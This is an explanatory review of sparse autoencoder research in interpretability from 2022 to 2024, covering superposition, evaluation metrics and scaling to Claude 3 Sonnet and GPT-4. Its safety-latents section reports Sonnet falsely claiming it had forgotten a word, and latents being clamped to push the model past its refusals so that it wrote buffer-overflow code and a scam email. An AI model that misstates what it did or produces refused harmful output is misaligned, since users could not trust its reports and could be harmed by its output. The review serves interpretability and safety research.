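# The sparse autoencoder boom of 2023–2025: how interpretability research committed to a method before testing its usefulness

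## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it was meant to do

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity with a few active units from a very large set. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or legal citations. SAEs are a method in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs by breaking them into understandable parts. From late 2023, SAEs took up a large share of the field's effort. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they were making SAE research a lower priority after SAEs did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. They also speculated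 that the field had over-invested in SAEs.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model's layers then update this list in turn. The numbers at any stage are the model's activations at that stage. A list of d numbers can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space, so researchers treat activations as vectors.

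Much SAE work focuses on the residual stream of the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the residual stream as the sum of a token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from this running total and adds its own result back, so layers communicate through the stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

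Other activations sit inside the layers, in blocks of units called neurons. Trying to understand a network by finding out what makes each neuron fire often fails, because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that such a neuron is active gives little information about what the model is processing. Reading the residual stream one coordinate at a time is even less promising, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get a model that behaves identically.

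SAE research starts from a different idea, the linear representation hypothesis, on which a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and not to a single neuron. Older evidence for it came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". If the hypothesis holds, an activation x is a weighted sum,

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is the strength with which that feature is present. "Feature" here means a concept that the model itself represents.

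That definition is loose, and the field never had a much better one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and used the last, which says that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this was slightly circular.

### Superposition

If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a space of n dimensions could hold only n features. *Toy Models of Superposition* described how a network might hold more by using almost perpendicular directions, whose number grows exponentially with n. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, so when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because overlapping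 features are then seldom active together.

Elhage and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, demonstrated this in tiny networks. They trained a network to compress five artificial features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When every feature was always present, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

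Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because a network with more features than neurons must have some neurons that take part in several features. But the experimenters knew what the features were only because they had made them, and nobody has a list of the features in a real language model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks. Superposition in language models was a hypothesis that researchers were still contesting in 2026.

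"Toy Models of Superposition" described three ways to deal with superposition: build models without it, find an ordinary model's feature directions after training, or combine the two. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt at the second.

### How the autoencoder works

Working out the directions afterwards is a case of dictionary learning, an older family of methods that express data as sparse combinations of learned directions. An SAE does it with two steps and a training objective:

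encoder: z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The input x is one activation vector of d numbers. W_enc holds m templates, one for each unit of the SAE, and multiplying it by x measures how well x matches each template. The bias b_enc shifts the threshold at which each unit fires. In the simplest case, σ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output z is a list of m strengths, most of them ideally zero. The units are called latents here to distinguish them from the model's features, because whether the two match is part of the later dispute.

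Each latent also has a direction, stored as a column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength, adds up the results, and adds a constant offset, b_dec. The output, x̂, is a reconstruction of x.

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, which is large when x̂ is far from x. The second is the sparsity penalty. Since strengths are never negative, ‖z‖₁ is their sum, and λ sets the weight of that sum in the loss. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a high λ switches more latents off and loses information, while a low λ gives a more accurate reconstruction that is harder to interpret.

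In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) fixed the length of every direction, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by making strengths small and directions long. The penalty also reduces the strengths of latents that should be active. Later variants such as TopK and JumpReLU were designed to avoid this by controlling sparsity in other ways.

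The number of directions in the dictionary, m, is much larger than the number of dimensions in the activation, d, because superposition implies more features than dimensions. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the open model Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents, 32 times the size of the activation. With so many directions, countless combinations add up to the same x, and only the sparsity requirement narrows the choice.

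Finding the sparsest combination exactly is computationally intractable in general, so an SAE approximates it with one matrix multiplication and a threshold, which takes little compute. Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tried stronger dictionary-learning methods but deliberately chose this weaker one, partly because it can handle billions of data points. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

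### Three directions in a plane

In a small example that shows both the method and its difficulty, three directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ of length 1 lie in a plane, 120° apart. Each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. The encoder uses the same three directions as its templates, as the SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues did, and the biases are zero.

| Activation x | Match with f₁, f₂, f₃ | Latents after ReLU | Rebuilt vector |
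|---|---|---|---|
| 2f₁ | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | 2f₁, exact |
| f₁ + f₂ | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂, half of x |

When one feature is active, the interference on the other two is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the SAE recovers x perfectly. When two are active, each lowers the other's reading by 0.5, and the SAE reconstructs x at only half its length. When all three are active at equal strength, they cancel to zero, and no encoder could detect them. The scheme therefore depends on features rarely being active together.

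It also depends on the penalty. With the templates scaled by 2/3 and every encoder bias set to 2/3, the SAE now gets both rows of the table exactly right. But when only f₁ is present, the latents are (4/3, 1/3, 1/3), so all three fire for one feature. The rebuilt vector is still perfect because the surplus cancels out, so the mistake doesn't show up in the reconstruction error. It does show up in the sparsity penalty, because these strengths add up to 2, while those of the correct answer, (1, 0, 0), add up to 1.

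### Scores, probes and baselines

Two numbers describe how well an SAE meets its own training objective. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one token, a quantity that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, treat as a setting with right and wrong values. Lower means sparser. Explained variance measures reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

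An explained variance of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means no better than guessing the average activation every time. Both L0 and explained variance can make an autoencoder look better than it is. For example, in the plane, with the zero-bias encoder, a data set made up equally of f₁ + f₂, f₁ + f₃ and f₂ + f₃ would give the correct L0 of 2 and an explained variance of 75%, even though every strength would be half its true value.

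Automated interpretation is meant to score how readable a latent is. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model reads text samples on which a latent fires, describes what they have in common, and uses that description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on other samples. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. One latent, described as responding to the letter W and words that begin with it, scored 0.55, while another, described as responding to legal terms and court cases, scored 0.19.

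A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a single property, such as harmful intent, in a model's activations. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, regard an SAE as a large set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet.

Steering means changing a model's output by adding or amplifying a direction in its activations. To steer with an SAE, Jørgensen and Hansen set one latent to a chosen value, decode, and add back the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Otherwise, the edit would mix the effect of the latent with the effect of the reconstruction error.

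Smith and colleagues use "downstream task" to mean a task that can be stated without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. Obtaining a good L0 therefore doesn't count. A baseline is the simpler method that a new one has to beat on such a task to be worth using. For detection, the natural baseline is a linear probe.

### The hope behind the method

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for, whereas an SAE needs no labels and so might find concepts that nobody had suspected. This was much of its appeal to people worried about AI safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate. They thought that being able to list *all* of a model's features was a promising way to do this, because one could then check that certain kinds of mechanism were absent. A complete list would also help with dangers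 that no one had foreseen.

Bricken and colleagues described more practical uses for a good decomposition. People could monitor a network for a particular feature, change its behaviour predictably by turning features up or down, or show that it had relied on a given property to produce an answer. The overall aim was a readable inventory of any model's concepts, which would make these tasks easier.

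The full version of this hope assumes more than superposition. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who later co-led the DeepMind project on harmful requests, identified the extra assumptions. One is that the model represents everything it uses as directions, when the evidence supports only the weaker claim that it represents many things this way. Another is that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. A network could contain directions that work like a loop counter in a program, which has a definite job but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output.

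Smith also doubted that a longer list is always better. A model might represent coloured shapes with three colour directions and three shape directions. A large enough SAE could learn nine latents, one for each combination, instead of recovering the simpler six-direction scheme. Smith still thought SAEs were worth pursuing, and worked on them, because they can be useful without the strong assumptions.

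### Interpretable, true and useful

Researchers can make three claims for an SAE, and much of the later argument comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another. The first is that its latents look interpretable, meaning that people or language models can describe what makes them fire. The second is that the latents are the model's own concepts, the variables it computes with. The third is that the latents are useful, meaning that they help someone do a job better or with fewer resources than the alternatives. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, makes a slightly finer distinction, dividing the second claim into recovering the right structure and identifying the computation the model actually performs.

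Interpretable latents need not be the model's own concepts, because an SAE is trained on activations that reflect the structure of the text as well as anything the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023 and addressed it, for the latents they studied closely, by showing that switching a latent off changed the model's predictions in the way its description implied. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the concern directly by training SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Automated interpretation rated the latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. This does not make the latents of trained models illusory, but a good average interpretability score cannot establish that they are the model's own concepts.

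Good reconstruction does not prove that an SAE has found the true features either. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four types of SAE they tried explained around 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Recovery may be easier or harder with real activations, but nobody can check without a list of their true features.

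Successful steering is better evidence, but it can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 counterexample by Makelov and co-workers, in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating a dormant pathway. The edit's success seemed to support an explanation of the model's normal behaviour that was wrong.

Whether an SAE is useful is partly separate from whether it describes the model accurately. Smith and colleagues pointed out that detecting deception or debugging a strange failure might need only a decent approximation to what the model computes. A latent could also match one of the model's concepts exactly and still have no practical value, if a probe trained on a few labelled examples detects the same concept more reliably. Usefulness also depends on the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of latents that track which language a text is in, which someone would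 amplify to control a model's output language but remove to build a search engine that works across languages. Testing usefulness is fairly straightforward for a concept that someone can already name and label, since the SAE and the probe can be compared on the same data. It is harder to devise a fair test for discovering concepts nobody had thought to label, which was the use that set SAEs apart from probes.

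## The first results, 2022–2023, and what they left untested

Three pieces of work made the early case for SAEs, all using artificial data or small models. In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture posted an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Cunningham and colleagues followed in September 2023, in a project that Sharkey supervised, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic in October. The Anthropic group, which had been exploring SAEs as one option among several, credited the interim report for concentrating on them.

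| | Sharkey and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations studied | Artificial vectors, then the neurons of a six-layer transformer | Mainly the residual streams of Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | The 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer |
| Number of latents | Up to 8 times the number of true features, and beyond | Twice the activation's dimensions in the main comparison | 512 to 131,072, with most analysis on 4,096 |
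| Main evidence | Recovery of known features | Automated scores and edits to one behaviour | Human and automated scores, and effects on predictions |
| Compared with | The known features | Coordinates, random directions and two older decompositions | Neurons |

### Known features in artificial data

Sharkey and colleagues drew feature directions at random, twice as many as there were dimensions, and made each data point by adding up a few of them. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The SAE was given only the sums. They scored it by finding the latent with the most similar direction to each true feature and averaging these similarities. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAE recovered the true directions almost completely, even when it had eight times as many latents as it needed. This mildly surprised them, because an SAE might have learned other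 directions that reconstructed the data just as well.

The result showed that a very simple method can undo superposition when the data fit the theory exactly. But the test was an easy one, with only twice as many features as dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues later used 32 times as many, and their SAEs mostly failed to recover the true features.

The language model had no list of true features to check against, so Sharkey and colleagues looked for two indirect signs that had accompanied success in the artificial data. The first was dead latents, which never fire, appearing once the dictionary was larger than necessary. The second was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, since correct dictionaries should match while incorrect ones could differ in many ways. But in the language model, even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, and dictionaries of different sizes often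 learned quite different directions. Their possible explanations included dictionaries that were too small, incomplete training, noise, and the absence of any consistent "ground truth" features in a real model. They asked readers to take one of the plots "with a very heavy pinch of salt". Sharkey later called the language-model results underwhelming and suspected that the SAEs were undertrained.

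The team followed up in early 2023 with a much smaller model, whose residual stream had 16 dimensions. Their slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, describe a random sample of 31 latents. Several had simple descriptions, such as Greek letters or the full stop after "Mr", but the team marked six as polysemantic or possibly so. They had not yet shown that latents were more monosemantic than neurons, or even than random directions, and listed this as a next step.

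### Automated scores on the Pythia models

Cunningham and colleagues took that step with two open language models. They used the automated interpretation described earlier, with GPT-4 writing the descriptions and GPT-3.5 using them to predict activations. They compared the sparse autoencoders' features with the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, and directions found by two standard methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, and ICA looks for directions whose values are distributed as differently as possible from a bell curve.

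Averaged over 150 latents per dictionary, SAE scores were well above those of all four alternatives in the early layers of the smaller model. But by layer 4 SAEs were level with ICA, and in the final layer they were barely ahead of the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the scoring method might partly explain the decline, since the meaning of a late latent may lie in its effect on what the model writes next, which GPT-4 did not see. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

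Two results in the appendices weaken the link between readable latents and superposition. Dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so a good score did not depend on finding more features than the space has dimensions. And as the sparsity penalty rose, reconstruction worsened smoothly, with no kink to mark a natural setting. The team took this as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists.

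They also tested whether latents affect behaviour. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, a model should continue with "Bob". The researchers ran the model on a version with a different name, such as Vanessa, and copied latent values from that run into the original run until the output changed to match. This took fewer and smaller edits with SAE latents than with PCA components. But the test covered only one simple behaviour and 50 examples.

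The SAE's reconstructions lost enough information that substituting them for one layer's activations in Pythia-70M raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, from 25 to 40. The method had "mixed success" on neurons, as opposed to the residual stream, because many latents stopped activating during training.

### "Towards Monosemanticity"

Bricken and colleagues studied a smaller model in far more detail. Robert Huben, a member of Cunningham's team, estimated in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) that the model had only about 200,000 parameters outside its token vocabulary. But Bricken's team trained its SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, compared with roughly 10 million for Cunningham's.

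They trusted no metric more than human judgement, so co-author Adam Jermyn scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The rubric awarded up to 14 points for a confident, specific description that fitted both the text on which a unit fired and the tokens it made more likely. Jermyn scored each unit at several activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to only one thing if one examines just their strongest examples. The median latent scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which meant that he could not form a hypothesis about it.

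A single person judged 162 latents and neurons, after the team had excluded the 11% of latents that never or almost never fired. But latents also did better in automated tests. When Anthropic's model Claude used a unit's description to predict which tokens the unit would promote, it was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Researchers studied a few latents much more closely. One fired mostly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. Holding this latent at a high value made the model produce Arabic text. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a latent whose activity had a 0.91 correlation with that of the first model's Arabic latent. Across the dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its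 closest match in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

The dictionary also included three latents that responded to base64, a scheme for writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. One of the three fired on strings that encode ordinary readable text. Nobody had been looking for this, and it was the best example from 2023 of the kind of discovery that researchers cannot make with probes.

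To check that the latents reflected more than patterns in the text, the team trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of that SAE's latents responded to single tokens, and the team could not make much sense of the others. The team judged this by inspecting the latents. Heap and colleagues later used automated scores, which showed little difference between trained and randomized models.

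### Replications and open code

Cunningham's and Bricken's teams learned of each other's work late, and Huben regarded the agreement between their results as a form of replication. Conjecture's original code was proprietary, but a June 2023 post, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, reproduced the result on artificial data with public code, so outsiders could check the method too.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, published *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) within three weeks of "Towards Monosemanticity". He trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on another one-layer model in about 12 hours on one graphics card. Replacing the layer with the SAE's reconstruction kept 92% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. Six of the first eight ordinary latents he examined seemed interpretable, though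 he noted that he had not studied this rigorously.

"Ordinary" here excludes the roughly 60% of latents that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000 and did not seem interpretable. Nearly all of these responded to the same direction, which Nanda could not explain and which reappeared when he trained from a different random start. Anthropic had found that the same kind of cluster took up most of its widest dictionaries, and a February 2024 note in its Transformer Circuits Thread called this a barrier to scaling up.

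In December 2023, Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller released dictionaries for all six layers of Pythia-70M, with the training code. *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* described the dictionaries as "decent, but not amazing". The set with 8,192 latents per layer had better reconstruction figures, but the set with 32,768 seemed to have more interpretable latents. Marks and Mueller suspected that the smaller set's "deceptively good-looking statistics" came from latents that fired very often and had no readable meaning. In one layer, deleting the 2,041 most frequent latents cut L0 from 175 to just under 40, while the share of the layer's contribution that the SAE preserved fell from 90% to 78%.

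These releases confirmed that other people could train SAEs on small models and find many readable latents, and they made further work much easier. Neither was designed to test whether the latents were the right ones or whether they helped with a practical task.

### What nobody had shown

The Anthropic team acknowledged that it was still unclear whether latents matched the model's own concepts. Bricken and colleagues took "an agnostic position" on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description. They had no systematic way to recognise a good dictionary, and wrote that they were "wandering in the dark" to some extent. Larger dictionaries also divided concepts more finely. The single base64 latent in a dictionary of 512 latents became three in one of 4,096, and more in one of 16,384. The team conjectured that an ideal set of features lay behind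 all these versions, but had not found it. A January 2024 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread still reported interpretable features without clear evidence that they were the "true" ones.

Sharkey had similar doubts. In a later review of the interim report, he wrote that SAEs probably did not learn the most functionally relevant features and that their latents were probably too fine-grained. But he expected SAEs to be "a pretty central method" for the foreseeable future.

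It was also unclear whether the results would hold in large models, since the largest model in any of this work was Pythia-410M. The one-layer model was an especially favourable case because a latent there affects the output almost linearly, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this might make their findings less likely to generalise. They calculated that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron, on a layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters, and thought that training it could cost more than training the original model. Sharkey and colleagues had given the same warning ten months earlier. Bricken and colleagues were still optimistic, because the obstacle now looked like the kind of hard engineering problem that leading AI companies are good at solving. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) later described scaling as a major concern at the time.

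The third gap was in testing usefulness. None of these papers or releases compared an SAE with a linear probe for detection, or with prompting or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) for changing a model's behaviour. Other people had barely started on such comparisons. On the forum LessWrong, where much of the early work appeared, the index page *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* lists one post from 2023 with "classification" in its title, a two-minute read from November. Marks and Mueller had trained their dictionaries for a practical application, but were still working on that application.

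### Why neurons were an easy baseline

Bricken and colleagues called it their most important claim that dictionary learning finds units much more monosemantic than neurons, and comparing latents with neurons made sense for testing that claim. But the comparison is little evidence of usefulness, because single neurons were not what an SAE had to replace. An SAE latent beats a neuron largely because it can point in any direction, and so can a linear probe, the natural alternative for detection. The coordinates of the residual stream were an even weaker baseline, since Cunningham and colleagues found them no more interpretable than random directions.

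Readability scores also give little weight to missed cases, which matter a lot in a detector. The Arabic latent did not fire on some instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent fired instead. Bricken and colleagues reasonably cared more about false alarms, because those reveal a polysemantic unit. But anyone using the dictionary to find Arabic text would have had to identify several latents and combine them, whereas a probe learns the combination from labelled examples. For Arabic, even a probe is unnecessary, since a few lines of code can check which characters a text contains. The researchers had picked such cases because they were easy to check independently, so the cases were good tests of what a latent responds to but weak evidence that anyone needed the latent.

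In the experiment with Alice and Bob, Cunningham and colleagues knew which name belonged in each sentence, so they could have made a harder comparison by testing the SAE's latents against directions computed from those labels. Instead they used PCA, which, like an SAE, works without labels. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) later proposed comparisons with labelled directions as a general way to evaluate SAEs. Such a test was feasible in 2023, when one of Cunningham's SAEs took under an hour to train on a single graphics card.

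## Scaling up in 2024: Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma Scope

Within a few months of each other, three companies tested whether SAEs would work on models far larger than those of 2023. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published results for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. In June, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported results for OpenAI's GPT-4. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) then described several hundred SAEs that anyone could download, trained on Google DeepMind's open Gemma 2 models.

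| | Templeton and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Lieberum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemma 2, in sizes 2B, 9B and 27B |
| Activations | Residual stream at the middle layer | Residual stream five-sixths of the way through | Three sites in every layer of 2B and 9B, and the residual stream at three layers of 27B |
| Largest dictionary | 34 million latents | 16 million latents | About 1 million latents |
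| What outsiders received | Browsable examples of what latents fire on | Training code, dictionaries for GPT-2 small, and a viewer for GPT-4's latents | The weights of every dictionary |

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. The share of dead latents, defined as those that never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, rose with size, from about 2% in the smallest SAE to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest therefore had only about 12 million working latents.

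Runs this large use too much compute for extensive trial and error, so the team first trained many SAEs with less compute and fitted scaling laws, which are empirical rules for how a result changes with the resources used. Loss fell roughly as a power of compute. The best numbers of latents and training steps also followed power laws, which the team used to decide how long to train the largest SAE.

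The scaling laws, though, predicted the SAE's own training loss. The team considered this a useful proxy because SAEs with low loss tended to have interpretable latents. However, it had also found that a different sparsity penalty improved the proxy metrics but made the latents less interpretable, and nobody knew why.

The latents were much more abstract than those from the one-layer model. One fired on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on errors such as division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. The team chose such examples partly because they were striking or easy to describe. It also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, the same easy baseline used in 2023, and the latents scored significantly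 higher on automated interpretation.

The team found some evidence that Sonnet used these latents in its reasoning. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and measured how much each latent mattered by setting it to zero. The five that contributed most to the answer "Sacramento" represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the sentence was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. Templeton and colleagues admitted that the example was somewhat cherry-picked, and that the method revealed no interesting intermediate steps for some other prompts.

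### Clamping and Golden Gate Claude

Clamping a latent means holding it at a chosen value while the model runs. Templeton and colleagues usually chose a multiple of the highest value they had observed. The bridge latent made Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when clamped to ten times its maximum. The code-error latent made the model invent an error message for correct code when clamped to three times its maximum. When clamped to a large negative value, the same latent made the model ignore a real bug and predict the output that correct code would have produced.

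The same week, Anthropic let the public try a version of Claude with the bridge latent turned up. The research demo, described in Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, stayed online for 24 hours. Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked the model to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

The demonstration made it obvious to anyone that the latent had a causal effect on a commercial model. But it was weak evidence of usefulness, since a written instruction can also make a chatbot talk about a bridge. Clamping a latent at five or ten times its observed maximum also pushes the model well outside its normal range, so the demonstration is less informative than the Kobe Bryant experiment about how the model ordinarily uses a latent. Templeton and colleagues said they were testing whether latents had the effects they expected, and had not rigorously compared them with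 other ways of steering.

### Safety-related latents

For people worried about AI risk, the most important result was a set of latents for dangerous topics and behaviour, including security holes and backdoors in code, flattery, secrecy, manipulation, biological weapons, and an agent biding its time while hiding its strength. Several changed Sonnet's behaviour when clamped. Clamping the unsafe-code latent made it write a program with a buffer overflow, and clamping the scam-email latent made it write a scam email that it would normally refuse to write.

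One case study came closer to a practical use. The team asked Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, and Sonnet falsely claimed that it had. Just before the reply, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. Clamping this latent to twice its maximum made Sonnet reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it, as did clamping a latent for openness and honesty. But the case study used a single simple prompt, and the researchers already knew that the answer was false.

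A model that has read many stories about betrayal should have some representation of betrayal, so finding one is little evidence of whether the model will betray anyone. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work did not show that any of the latents were *actually* useful for safety, only that many seemed *plausibly* useful.

They did make one comparison of the kind missing in 2023, between SAE latents and directions found without an SAE. For a few concepts, they took the examples they had used to find a latent and computed a direction by subtracting the negative examples' activations from the positive examples' activations. They could not interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them, and in most cases steering with them failed even where steering with the latent had worked.

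This was a real advantage for SAEs, but the conditions favoured them. The rival directions came from a handful of examples at most, while the SAE had already learned from a huge number of activations. Someone who needs a detector for one important concept can usually collect more examples. The researchers acknowledged that their result applied to the "few-shot" case, and that they did not yet know whether the advantage would be compelling in practice. They argued more broadly that an SAE has to be trained only once, after which finding a direction for a new concept typically takes only a few prompts, whereas a probe may need its own data set.

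### An incomplete list at a high price

Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended heavily on how common it was in the training data. As a rough rule, a concept had an even chance of having one if it appeared about once per N tokens, where N is the number of working latents. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working latents for an even chance.

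This weakened the hope of a complete list of features. The rarest concepts are the most likely to be missing, and there is no reason to expect dangerous ones to be common. The information may still be present when a concept has no latent of its own, since several broader latents can identify it together. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City, but someone searching the dictionary for a New York City latent would not find one.

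Larger dictionaries also split concepts up, as they had in the one-layer model. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Other latents, such as a group for earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Sonnet has. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short, and that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet had. They concluded that the field needed significantly more efficient algorithms.

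### GPT-4

Gao and colleagues focused on the training method. Their SAE used TopK, which fixes L0 by keeping the k strongest latents on each token and setting the rest to zero. To reduce the number of dead latents, they started the encoder's templates in the same directions as the decoder's and added a second loss that trained dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Up to 90% of latents died in some tests without such measures, but only 7% died in the GPT-4 dictionary that used them, which had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens.

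They also fitted a law for how the error depends on both k and the number of latents, n. With k set to 32, their constants for GPT-4 give approximately

unexplained share of variance = 1.5 × n^(−0.16) + 0.20

The first term shrinks slowly as the dictionary grows. A 128-fold increase, from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million, lowers the unexplained share of the variance from about 42% to about 30%. The second term does not shrink, so if the law held indefinitely, no dictionary with 32 active latents could explain more than about 80% of the variance. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise, or structure that an SAE cannot capture. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

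A lower error would not necessarily mean a better dictionary, however. As Gao and colleagues pointed out, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible activation its own latent, and this would explain nothing. They therefore evaluated their SAEs in four other ways:

- **Downstream loss:** how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations.
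- **Probe loss:** how well the best single latent separates the two classes in each of 61 labelled data sets, on subjects such as sentiment and language.
- **Explainability:** whether a simple description of a latent covers the cases where it fires and excludes those where it doesn't.
- **Ablation sparsity:** whether switching off one latent affects only a few of the model's possible next tokens.

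The third measure addressed a weakness in existing automated scores, which could reward descriptions that were too broad. For example, one latent fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covered every "stop" still scored well. Checking for such false alarms with GPT-4 was too expensive, so the team used a method that describes latents as short patterns of tokens, although it can capture only simple patterns.

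SAEs with more latents generally did better on these measures. The best number of *active* latents was less clear, because increasing it made descriptions worse but improved probe loss and ablation sparsity, up to a point. Probe loss is the closest of these measures to a practical task because it uses labelled data, but the latents were again compared only with individual coordinates of the residual stream, not with an ordinary linear probe.

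On the first measure, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute when the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstruction replaced the activations at one layer. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the measure that earlier papers had used. A score of zero on that measure corresponds to setting all the activations at that layer to zero, which damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The 10% figure is also biased, because loss falls slowly as compute increases, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large drop in compute. Even so, anyone studying GPT-4 through this SAE would have been studying a noticeably weaker model.

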